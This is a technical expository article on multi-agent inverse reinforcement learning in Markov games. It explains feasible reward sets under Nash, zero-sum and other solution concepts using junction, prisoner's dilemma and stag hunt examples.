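# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning in Markov games

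## Markov games and the problem of inferring rewards from play

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what several interacting agents want from a record of their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward (a number for the agent to accumulate) and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Researchers posed this problem for a single agent around 2000 and extended it to several agents about a decade later.

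Suppose two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. Driver 1 goes, and driver 2 waits a second and then crosses. Driver 2 may be patient, or may be in a terrible hurry but quite sure that driver 1 will not stop. Both explanations fit the same behavior, even if an observer records it a thousand times. The observer therefore cannot infer what each driver cares about without assuming something about what each expected the other to do.

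### The Markov game

The usual model for such a situation is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Shapley introduced it, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022). Littman (1994) proposed it in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* as a basis for reinforcement learning, whose mathematics had until then treated any other agent as a fixed part of the environment.

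A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions. In each state $s$, all agents act at once. Their joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines the reward $r_i(s,a)$ that each agent receives and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

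Suppose each driver at the junction chooses every second whether to go or wait, and the state is which drivers are still at the line. A driver receives a reward of 1 for crossing safely and 0 for waiting. A collision gives both drivers −10 and ends the game. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Once one car has crossed, the other can follow a second later at no risk. These numbers are illustrative, and in the inverse problem the observer does not know the rewards.

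A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a joint policy $\pi$ contains one policy for every agent. The value of a state to agent $i$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

This value depends on every agent's policy. If we fix the other agents' policies and average agent $i$'s rewards and the transition probabilities over their actions, we get a decision problem for agent $i$ alone, called the induced single-agent problem. An optimal policy for this problem is a best response to the other agents' policies.

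Suppose driver 2 goes with probability $q$ in any second when both cars are at the line. Going at once is then worth $1-11q$ to driver 1, and waiting until driver 2 has left is worth $0.9q/(0.1+0.9q)$. If $q$ is 1%, going is worth 0.89 and waiting about 0.08. If $q$ is 20%, going is worth −1.2 and waiting about 0.64. Driver 1's best response changes from going to waiting when $q$ rises above roughly 6%, even though driver 1's rewards stay the same.

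### What counts as reasonable play

With one agent, a policy is optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. With several agents, there is usually no such policy, because how well a policy does depends on how the other agents play. Littman showed this with a small soccer game on a four-by-five grid. A player trained by ordinary Q-learning, a single-agent method, against a randomly moving opponent won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent, 26.1% against a hand-written opponent, and none against a challenger that Littman trained to beat it. The best play in such games can also be random, as in rock, paper, scissors, where any predictable player loses.

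So the observer needs a solution concept, a rule that picks out which joint policies count as reasonable play for given rewards. The most common choice is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Put differently, everyone plays a best response to everyone else:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i',$$

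where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. Other solution concepts suit teams, strict opponents or players who are still learning, and each leads to a different inverse problem.

The formula doesn't specify which states $s$ it covers, and the choice matters for inference. One version covers only the state where play starts. Suppose driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always lets driver 1 pass. Suppose also that driver 1's policy is to stay at the line forever if driver 2 ever leaves first. Driver 2 never leaves first, so this part of the policy doesn't reduce driver 1's reward, and the joint policy passes the test in the starting state. It fails in the state where driver 1 is alone at the line, because driver 1 could earn 1 by crossing.

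The stricter version requires the inequality to hold in every state, including those that play never reaches. Deng and colleagues call a joint policy that meets this requirement a Markov perfect equilibrium. They value it partly because it rules out empty threats, such as a promise to ram anyone who edges forward, which can deter others only as long as nobody tests it. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also define equilibrium over all states. The drawback is that an observer must know or assume what the agents would have done in situations missing from the record.

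Shapley proved that equilibria of the strict kind exist when two agents have exactly opposed rewards, and Fink extended the result to any number of agents with any rewards. Deng and colleagues proved that computing even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. The inverse problem avoids some of this difficulty because the observer already has the joint policy and only needs to check it against candidate rewards, one induced single-agent problem at a time.

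### Inferring the reward of one agent

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to describe all the rewards that make a given policy optimal for a single agent. In the simplest case there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the actions carry labels such that the observed policy always picks $a_1$. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, and $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

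$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0,$$

as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces the result. The term $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is just the list of state values under the observed policy. The inequality therefore means that in no state would a single departure from the policy lead, on average, to a better next state.

If $R=0$, both sides are zero. An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one policy over another, so $R=0$ is consistent with every possible record. The same is true of any constant reward. Ng and Russell responded with rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that fit the record. They preferred rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best one by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards, which in practice means zero in most states. Both preferences fit into a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve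 quickly. However, they are assumptions about what motives look like, and the record provides no evidence for them.

A second kind of ambiguity survives even if one throws out the silly rewards. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path the additions cancel in pairs:

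$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's value from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so comparisons between policies don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without more knowledge of the environment.

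The junction example shows how much potential shaping can change a reward without changing behaviour. If driver 1 has a potential of 1 while still at the line and 0 afterwards, the reward for crossing falls from 1 to 0, each second of waiting now gives −0.1, and a collision gives −11. The original reward describes a driver who likes getting across, while the new one describes a driver who is indifferent to crossing and hates waiting. Both drivers behave identically against any driver 2, so no amount of recorded driving can distinguish them.

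Real drivers are also inconsistent, and a model that assumes perfect optimality cannot explain even one mistake. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for mistakes by finding the most random behaviour that still matches the record on chosen statistics, such as average speed or distance from other cars. In its usual form, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action, with a bonus for keeping later choices random, and $\tau$ is a noise parameter. The observer then searches for the reward under which the recorded actions are most probable. How often a driver chooses each action now indicates how strongly they prefer it. If a driver goes nine times out of ten, they value going over waiting by $\tau\ln 9$, or about $2.2\tau$. Zero reward no longer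 explains all behaviour, since it predicts that the driver will go or wait with equal probability. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two rewards produce the same policy of this type exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by moving reward among possible next states without changing its average. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds changes to the reward in places that the agent's behaviour never reaches.

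### What further agents add

One could treat each driver as a lone agent and the other car as part of the environment, which works as long as the other car's policy stays fixed. If driver 2 learns or adapts, driver 1's environment changes too, and a reward fitted to the old environment may predict badly in the new one. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) identifies this instability as a reason why the gap between learned and true objectives widens as the number of agents grows.

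A Markov game can also have several equilibria. In one equilibrium of the junction game, driver 1 goes first, which is worth 1 to driver 1 and 0.9 to driver 2. Another is its mirror image. In a third, each driver goes with a probability of about 6% every second, which is worth only about 0.35 to each. All three are Nash equilibria in every state, under the same rewards. A single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so it hardly matters which one an observer sees. Freihaut and Ramponi call the loss of this property the first fundamental difference between the single-agent and multi-agent problems. With several equilibria, an observer who has the correct rewards may still fail to predict what the drivers do next.

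Driver 1's reward also depends on both drivers' actions, so there are four numbers to infer instead of the two for a lone driver, and each additional driver doubles the count. If driver 2 always gives way, the record gives no information about half of these numbers, which are driver 1's rewards when driver 2 goes. Driver 1 would go first whether they dreaded a collision or enjoyed one. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, proved a general version of this for games in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds. In some of these games, an observer who sees only the responses to one fixed policy cannot choose a good policy of their own, even with unlimited data.

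### The first multi-agent methods

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied four traffic signals at neighbouring junctions. They assumed that a central controller picks the joint action to maximise a weighted sum of the signals' rewards. They derived a version of Ng and Russell's condition for that sum, using long-run average reward instead of discounted reward. As with the original condition, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it. The joint problem had about 40 million states, so they gave the signals equal weights and solved for each one separately, with 81 states per signal.

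The demonstrations came from hand-written priority rules. A controller that learned from the inferred rewards copied those rules more and more closely up to about 8,000 examples, then diverged from them and kept queues nearly constant where the rules let them grow. Natarajan and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one for traffic control, but it raises doubts about the inference. The method assumes the rules were optimal for easing congestion. If they had been, no controller could have done better, so the inferred rewards probably don't describe what the rules were maximising. The set-up also has no strategic conflict, as *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) points out.

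In *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012) extended the problem to agents with conflicting interests. They assumed that the agents play a Nash equilibrium and that the observer knows every agent's policy. The observer can then solve for each agent's reward independently, with nearly the same formulation as for one agent, because at an equilibrium each agent is optimal in the single-agent problem induced by the others' fixed policies. But each of these problems has the same ambiguities as single-agent inverse reinforcement learning, and it constrains an agent's reward only after averaging over what the others actually do. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, later distinguished five versions of the two-player problem by their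 solution concepts.

### Who wants such inference

Ng and Russell, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), had two uses in mind for inverse reinforcement learning: modelling how people and animals learn, and finding rewards on which to build a capable artificial agent. Current multi-agent work still serves the first. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) inferred separate rewards for leaders and followers among foraging animals, using only fixed recordings. Neuroscientists could then look for the inferred values in neural recordings, trial by trial. Zhang and colleagues say that they offer one reward that fits each animal's behaviour, and do not claim that it is the true one.

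Other researchers infer rewards to predict behaviour. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) models a driver who may cut into a tight gap and a second driver who may yield, and fits their rewards to recordings from German highways. At best, 51.0% of the cut-ins predicted by the fitted models happened, compared with 4.4% for an earlier game model with rewards derived from physics. The earlier model covered lane changes in general, so the comparison somewhat favours the new models.

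Regulators and defenders want to know what agents would do under rules that nobody has tried yet. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) proposes using inferred rewards to audit firms' pricing and simulate markets. Bergerault and colleagues consider rangers planning patrols against poachers. A reward that fits how poachers responded to last year's patrols may badly mispredict their response to a new route, so the rangers deliberately vary the patrols to learn what the poachers want.

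## The rewards consistent with an observed Nash equilibrium

Suppose an observer has watched the two drivers long enough to know how likely each is to go or wait in every state, and assumes that this joint policy is a Nash equilibrium in every state. The feasible reward set contains all rewards under which that assumption holds. Freihaut and Ramponi define it this way for Markov games with any number of agents and for both deterministic and random policies. All rewards in the set fit the observed policy equally well, so a method that picks one must rely on something besides that policy and the equilibrium assumption.

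### Deriving the set

The derivation takes one agent at a time. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same step to turn a problem with $N$ agents into $N$ single-agent problems. In agent $i$'s induced single-agent problem, the reward and the transition probabilities are averages over the other agents' actions:

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

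Let $V_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s value in state $s$ under the observed joint policy. If agent $i$ plays $a_i$ once in state $s$ and then returns to the observed policy, its expected return is $\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)V_i(s')$. The penalty $A_i(s,a_i)$ is $V_i(s)$ minus this expected return.

At an equilibrium no penalty is negative, because a negative penalty would mean that the agent gains by deviating. $V_i(s)$ is also the average of what the agent's played actions are worth, so the penalties on those actions average to zero. Since none of them is negative, each one is zero. Rearranging the definition of the penalty gives

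$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,a_i),$$

where $A_i\ge 0$ for every action and $A_i=0$ for every action that the agent plays with positive probability.

Conversely, if we choose any numbers $V_i(s)$ and any penalties that obey these two rules, the formula gives a feasible averaged reward $\bar r_i$. In each state, $V_i(s)$ then equals the highest return the agent can get by taking one action and receiving the discounted value $V_i$ of the next state. With $\gamma<1$, only the agent's optimal value function has this property. The observed policy achieves this optimal value because it uses only actions without a penalty. So the formula produces every feasible averaged reward and no others.

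In the equilibrium where driver 2 always waits, let driver 1's value be $v$ at the line and 0 after crossing. The formula then gives driver 1 a reward of $v$ for going and $0.1v-A$ for waiting. Setting $v=1$ and $A=0.1$ recovers the original rewards of 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting. Keeping $A=0.1$ and setting $v=0$ gives the driver who merely hates waiting. With $v=-5$ and the same $A$, the reward is $-5$ for crossing and $-0.6$ for each second of waiting. This driver dislikes crossing but goes anyway, because waiting forever would have a value of $-6$.

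Freihaut and Ramponi write the same result as a condition on averages. Averaged over what the others do, an action that the agent plays has no advantage over the observed policy, and an unplayed action has none or a negative one. They also give a matrix version, which extends Ng and Russell's inequality to several agents:

$$(\pi-\tilde\pi)\,(I-\gamma P\pi)^{-1}R_i\;\ge\;0.$$

$R_i$ lists agent $i$'s reward for every state and joint action, and the inverse turns these rewards into long-run values. The matrix $\pi$ averages these values over the observed joint policy, and $\tilde\pi$ does the same with agent $i$ switched to one fixed action. Each choice of agent, state and action gives one linear inequality, so checking a candidate reward is easy.

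Freihaut and Ramponi's explicit formula for deterministic play, as printed, also constrains an agent's reward for joint actions in which the *other* agents depart from their observed policies. The equilibrium condition doesn't constrain those rewards, and their own example, discussed below, correctly treats them as free.

### Counting what stays free

With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, one agent's reward has $k^n$ entries in every state, one for each joint action. The formula involves only $k$ averages of these entries, and choosing the free number $V_i(s)$ satisfies one of the $k$ conditions on them, which leaves $k-1$. Each is an equation if the agent plays the corresponding action and an inequality if not. For two agents with two actions each, the reward has 4 entries and 1 condition per state, while for four agents with five actions each, it has 625 entries and 4 conditions.

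The conditions are also linear, so the sum of two feasible rewards is feasible, as is any positive multiple of a feasible reward. Each condition involves only one agent's reward, so any feasible reward for agent 1 can be paired with any feasible reward for agent 2. An observer therefore cannot tell from an equilibrium whether the agents' interests agree or conflict without assuming some link between their rewards.

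An observer can reduce the number of unknown reward values by restricting the form of the reward. Zhang and colleagues let each animal's reward depend only on the state in which it arrives, which gives one number per state for each animal, however many other animals there are. But they point out that if the new state records what everyone just did, a reward of this form can express any preference over joint actions. The restriction therefore doesn't rule out any of these preferences in a laboratory game that displays both players' choices after each round.

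### Two agents who choose at random

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose A or B at the same moment. Each picks A half the time, independently of the other, and their choices have no later consequences. Let $d$ be what an agent gains by matching its partner when the partner plays A:

$$d=r(A,A)-r(B,A),\qquad e=r(B,B)-r(A,B),$$

where the first letter is the agent's own action. So $e$ is the gain from matching when the partner plays B. An agent who plays both actions must be indifferent between them. Since the partner plays A half the time, this requires $\tfrac12 d=\tfrac12 e$, or simply $d=e$.

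The common value of $d$ and $e$ can be positive, negative or zero, and it can differ between the two agents, so three very different games produce the same record.

| Agent 1's gain from matching | Agent 2's gain from matching | The game | Equilibria without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Both want to match | Both play A, or both play B |
| −1 | −1 | Both want to differ | One plays A and the other plays B |
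| +1 | −1 | One chases and the other evades | None |

In all three games, each pair of actions occurs a quarter of the time. But if agent 2 could see agent 1's choice before moving, it would copy that choice in the first game and do the opposite in the other two. An observer with a thousand rounds of data would have no basis for predicting whether agent 2 would copy agent 1 or do the opposite.

Unequal frequencies reveal a little more. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, indifference requires $p\,d=(1-p)\,e$. When $p=0.8$, for example, $e=4d$, so the agent cares four times as much about matching on B as on A, or four times as much about *not* matching, and the frequencies don't determine which. The information about the agent's reward comes from the partner's frequencies, because the agent's own frequencies only have to keep the partner indifferent. This is peculiar to exact equilibrium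 with random play, so the inference depends heavily on whether real agents are exactly indifferent.

### A prisoner's dilemma without the dilemma

Even an observer who knew every gain from deviating could not fully determine the rewards. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents cooperates or defects. An agent might receive 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Subtracting 4 from an agent's reward whenever the other agent cooperates changes the rewards but leaves every gain from deviating the same.

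| The agent's action | Other cooperates: before | Other cooperates: after | Other defects: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting still earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Both agents defect in either game, and each would respond to any change in the other's behaviour the same way in both games. But in the first game, a binding contract to cooperate would raise each agent's reward from 1 to 3. In the second, mutual defection already gives each agent the most it can get, and the same contract would lower each agent's reward from 1 to −1. A mediator who wanted to help the agents but knew only how they play could not tell whether to offer the contract.

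Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call two such games strategically equivalent. This means that each player's gain or loss from changing only their own action is the same in both games, for every combination of the others' actions. Nash equilibria depend only on these differences, so strategically equivalent games have the same equilibria. Candogan and colleagues call the part of the rewards that doesn't affect these differences the nonstrategic component. For each agent, it has one free number for every combination of the others' actions, or $k^{n-1}$ numbers for $n$ agents with $k$ actions each. With four agents and five actions each, an agent's reward has 625 entries, and 125 degrees of freedom would remain even if an observer saw the agent respond to every possible policy of the others.

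The nonstrategic component determines how good the equilibria are. Candogan and colleagues show that changing it alone can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The subtraction of 4 does this to the prisoner's dilemma. An observer of one-shot play can't infer how much an agent gains or loses from what others do, and so can't tell whether a group is stuck in an outcome that all its members dislike.

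The feasible reward set is much larger than a class of strategically equivalent games. An observer who sees mutual defection learns only that defecting against a defector is at least as good as cooperating with one. The set also allows rescaling each agent's rewards by a different positive number. *Decomposition of games* (2019) also counts games that differ by such a rescaling as strategically equivalent, and finds that games equivalent in this wider sense can have quite different decompositions of the kind Candogan and colleagues propose.

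Someone who only wants to predict or influence play may not need the nonstrategic component of the reward. For a similar reason, Bergerault and colleagues don't try to recover the exact reward, but look for one that induces approximately the same best responses. Such a reward isn't enough to determine whether the agents are well off.

### What movement between states adds

A Markov game offers some evidence about how others' actions affect an agent, because agents can influence the next state. If others behave differently in different states, an agent who cares about their behaviour has a reason to seek some states and avoid others.

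Suppose the prisoner's dilemma takes place in two rooms. Agent 1's partner always cooperates in the left room and always defects in the right room. Agent 1 defects in both. It can move permanently from the right room to the left by skipping a round and paying a price $c$. With the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$ and moving is worth $0.9\times 50-c=45-c$, so agent 1 would pay up to 35. After the subtraction of 4, defecting earns 1 in either room. Moving is then worth $9-c$, so agent 1 would stay even if the move were free. An observer who sees agent 1 pay 20 to move can therefore rule out the second set of rewards, provided they know how much the payment matters to agent 1 on the same scale as the rewards.

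But agent 1 may also just like the left room. The feasible set constrains the average reward in each room given how the partner there behaves, and the partner in the left room never defects. Agent 1's reward for meeting a defector there is therefore unconstrained, and could equal its reward for meeting a cooperator. To conclude that agent 1 moved because the partner cooperates, the observer must assume that the same pair of actions gives the same reward in both rooms. This assumption may be sensible, but it doesn't come from the observed behavior.

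An observer cannot detect potential shaping from equilibrium play, no matter how many states the agents visit. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the single-agent theorem to Markov games with any rewards. Each agent $i$ gets its own potential $\Phi_i$, and its reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ increases by $\gamma\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)$. The new game has the same Nash equilibria as the original, but agent $i$'s equilibrium value in state $s$ changes by $-\Phi_i(s)$. The $V_i$ terms in the feasible set are potential shaping with $\Phi_i=-V_i$.

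Lu and colleagues wanted to help agents learn faster in games such as soccer, where a player receives nothing until someone scores. Extra rewards for intermediate progress can speed up learning, and the theorem guarantees that shaping rewards don't change the equilibria. Agents also can't exploit these bonuses by going in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for a single agent that individual steps around a loop may carry positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total by looping. For an observer inferring the rewards, the theorem means that a separate function of the state remains free for each agent, and seeing all of the game's equilibria would not narrow it down.

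By the theorem's converse, an addition that depends only on the states before and after a move but does not have the potential form may change the equilibria in some game. The converse does not cover additions that depend on actions. In a game with a single state, shaping can only add a constant to each agent's reward. Subtracting 4 from an agent's reward when its partner cooperates does not add a constant, yet it leaves every one-shot equilibrium in place. These are separate kinds of freedom in the rewards, and a Markov game can have both.

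### Solving the game again

An observer who only wants to reproduce the recorded behaviour can copy the policies. Rewards become useful when something changes, for example when a planner adds a lane to the junction and wants to know how the drivers will adapt. The planner then has to solve the new game under the inferred rewards. But the feasible set guarantees only that the observed joint policy is *an* equilibrium. There may be others, and a solver may well find one of them.

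This can happen even if the game stays the same. If the observer sees only mutual defection in the original prisoner's dilemma, nobody ever defects against a cooperator, so the observer could guess that doing so earns 2 instead of 5. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under this guess. But cooperating with a cooperator earns 3, so mutual cooperation is now also an equilibrium, and a much better one for both agents. A sensible solver would choose it. Under the true rewards, however, either agent would gain 2 per round by defecting from it, which is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$ if they play indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9.

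This figure is the exploitability of the new joint policy under the true rewards, meaning the most any agent could gain by deviating alone. Freihaut and Ramponi call this measure the Nash imitation gap. They need it because different equilibria of one game can have different values, so the usual single-agent test of comparing the learned policy's value with the observed policy's fails here.

Their main result on Nash play is that a reward from the feasible set can lead to a joint policy whose exploitability is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, even if the observer knows the observed equilibrium and the transition probabilities exactly. This is the worst possible order for bounded rewards, because no value can exceed the largest reward times $1/(1-\gamma)$.

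The proof uses a game in which two agents first choose between $a_1$ and $a_2$. If they match, they move to a state, different for each action, where both receive a reward of 1 at every step. If they don't match, they move to a state where the reward is always 0. The first move itself gives them rewards of 3 and 2 if both choose $a_1$, 2 and 3 if both choose $a_2$, and 0 otherwise. The observer sees both agents choose $a_1$. One reward function consistent with this observation gives 1 at every step after a mismatch and −1 at every step after both choose $a_2$. With suitable rewards for the first move, both mismatches become equilibria. Agents who play a mismatch in the real game always receive 0, and with a discount factor of 0.9, one of them could have gained 11 or 12 by switching. A solver that picks at random among the three deterministic equilibria picks a mismatch two times out of three.

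Freihaut and Ramponi state the result for any method that picks a non-constant feasible reward, but their proof shows only that one such choice is bad. The true reward is also feasible, and a method that happened to pick it would lead only to real equilibria. The example also depends on exact ties. Under the bad reward, each agent is indifferent between matching on $a_1$ and deviating to a mismatch, and if the observer required even a slight preference for the observed actions, both false equilibria would disappear. But the problem can also arise without ties. In the prisoner's dilemma above, every agent strictly prefers its action in both the observed equilibrium and the false one.

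A feasible reward can remove real equilibria as well as add false ones. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate both with a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare and want to make the same choice. If the observer sees both hunt stag, the only condition on hunter 1's reward is that stag is at least as good as hare when hunter 2 hunts stag. One feasible reward gives each hunter 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they differ and −1 if both hunt hare. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Another feasible reward gives each hunter −10 if both hunt hare. A hunter who expects the other to hunt hare then strongly prefers stag, and the two outcomes in which the hunters differ become equilibria.

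Freihaut and Ramponi also tested how often this happens in their two-action game. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they chose a reward that made the observed equilibrium feasible, solved the game again, and picked one of the resulting equilibria at random. This produced new equilibria that agents could exploit under the true rewards.

A second experiment is more encouraging. Two agents crossed a three-by-three grid to reach their goals, and Freihaut and Ramponi inferred rewards from a single equilibrium, choosing feasible rewards that favoured the observed actions by a wide margin. When they then put an obstacle in the middle of the grid, agents that copied the recorded behaviour failed, and agent 1 never reached its goal. Agents trained on the inferred rewards did better. So one equilibrium can be enough in practice, at least in a very simple world and with a good rule for choosing among the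 feasible rewards. Their rule was to prefer a wide margin, which doesn't follow from assuming that the agents play an equilibrium.

### Seeing more equilibria or more environments

If agents with the same rewards settle on different equilibria, an observer who sees several of these equilibria can keep only the rewards that are feasible for all of them. Suppose the two agents who flip between A and B live in one town, and a pair with the same rewards in another town always plays A. The second pair's play implies that $d\ge 0$ for both agents, which rules out the games in which either agent wants to differ from the other. As Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge, Fu and colleagues had already pointed out the limits of learning from one equilibrium.

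Freihaut and Ramponi also define a smaller feasible set, which contains only rewards that support every equilibrium of the true game. They concede that it is hard to use, because computing even one equilibrium of a general Markov game is intractable. It also requires knowledge of behaviour that the observer may never see. For example, drivers in one country nearly all follow the same convention at a junction, and nobody has records of them following the opposite one. In a game where one agent chases and the other evades, there is only one equilibrium to observe.

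Observing more equilibria doesn't rule out the all-zero reward, because that reward is consistent with any exact Nash equilibrium. To avoid having to choose among equilibria, Freihaut and Ramponi use games that add a bonus for randomness. They describe these games as having a unique equilibrium.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, also assume noisy choices, and work out how much variety an observer would need to recover a reward up to a constant. They study a firm that decides whether to enter a market where a rival may be present. If the firm's profit is high with the rival in and low with the rival out, its behaviour can look exactly like that of a firm whose profit never depends on the rival, as long as the averages agree. Seeing the rival follow different policies helps to separate these cases. Changes in how actions lead to future states help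 to separate current profit from the value of what comes later, which removes the potential-shaping ambiguity. Liu and Lin prove that neither kind of variation can replace the other. With $M$ states, $B$ possible combinations of rivals' actions and no restrictions on the reward, the observer needs at least two sets of transition probabilities and

$$\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil$$

different rival policies. For two states and one rival with two actions, this means three policies. With two states and two such rivals, it means seven.

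Even a theoretically sufficient number of policies may not determine the rewards in practice, because the policies can be nearly identical. Liu and Lin studied 241 US airline routes on which both American and Southwest appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so the data contain few observations of American's behaviour when Southwest was inactive. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs had an uncertainty interval about six times as wide as the range of American's observed behaviour. They estimate that narrowing the interval to the width of that range would take about 35 times as much information.

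## Inference from zero-sum, team, correlated and no-regret play

An observer often knows something about the agents before seeing them act. Chess players want opposite things, members of a basketball team want the same thing, and drivers at traffic lights respond to a common signal. Each of these facts suggests a different solution concept, and the choice of concept changes which rewards are feasible. The two agents in the earlier example, who each play A half the time, have eight rewards between them, one per agent for each of the four joint actions. If their play is a Nash equilibrium, each agent's rewards must satisfy one equation, $d=e$, which leaves six dimensions free.

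### Opponents

In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so $r_2=-r_1$. The usual solution concept is minimax play, in which each agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case return against any opponent policy. This coincides with Nash equilibrium, and all equilibria have the same value.

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, derived the condition on rewards for Markov games. Write $Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$ for agent 1's reward from a joint action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The observed policies are minimax exactly when, in every state,

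$$\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)\;\le\;V_1(s)\;\le\;\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where the left inequality holds for every action $a_1$ and the right one for every action $a_2$. Agent 1 cannot raise the value by switching actions, and agent 2 cannot lower it. Both inequalities now constrain the same reward function.

For the agents who play A half the time, both inequalities become equations:

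$$r_1(A,A)+r_1(A,B)=r_1(B,A)+r_1(B,B),$$
$$r_1(A,A)+r_1(B,A)=r_1(A,B)+r_1(B,B).$$

Adding the two equations gives $r_1(A,A)=r_1(B,B)$, and subtracting them gives $r_1(A,B)=r_1(B,A)$. So agent 1 gets one reward for matching and another for not matching, and agent 2 gets the negatives. This leaves two of the six dimensions. The observer still can't tell which agent is chasing and which is evading, because either reward may be larger.

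In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) describe the zero-sum feasible set as the part of the general feasible set where the two agents' payoffs sum to zero. They warn that applying the same restriction to an estimate of the general set may miss part of the zero-sum set, and that loosening the restriction may include payoffs outside it.

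To pick one reward from the set, Lin, Beling and Cogill start from a prior, a guess $\mu$ at all the rewards together with a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how uncertain the guesses are and how they are related. Their programme finds the feasible reward closest to the guess:

$$\min_r\ \tfrac12\,(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)\quad\text{subject to the minimax inequalities.}$$

Suppose the observer guesses that agent 1 gets a reward of 1 when both agents play A and 0 otherwise, and is equally unsure about all four rewards. The closest feasible reward function gives agent 1 a half when the actions match and 0 when they don't, so agent 1 is the chaser. If the guess had been −1 instead of 1, agent 1 would be the evader. The observed play makes the reward function symmetric, but its sign comes from the prior. If the guess is zero everywhere, the inferred reward is also zero everywhere.

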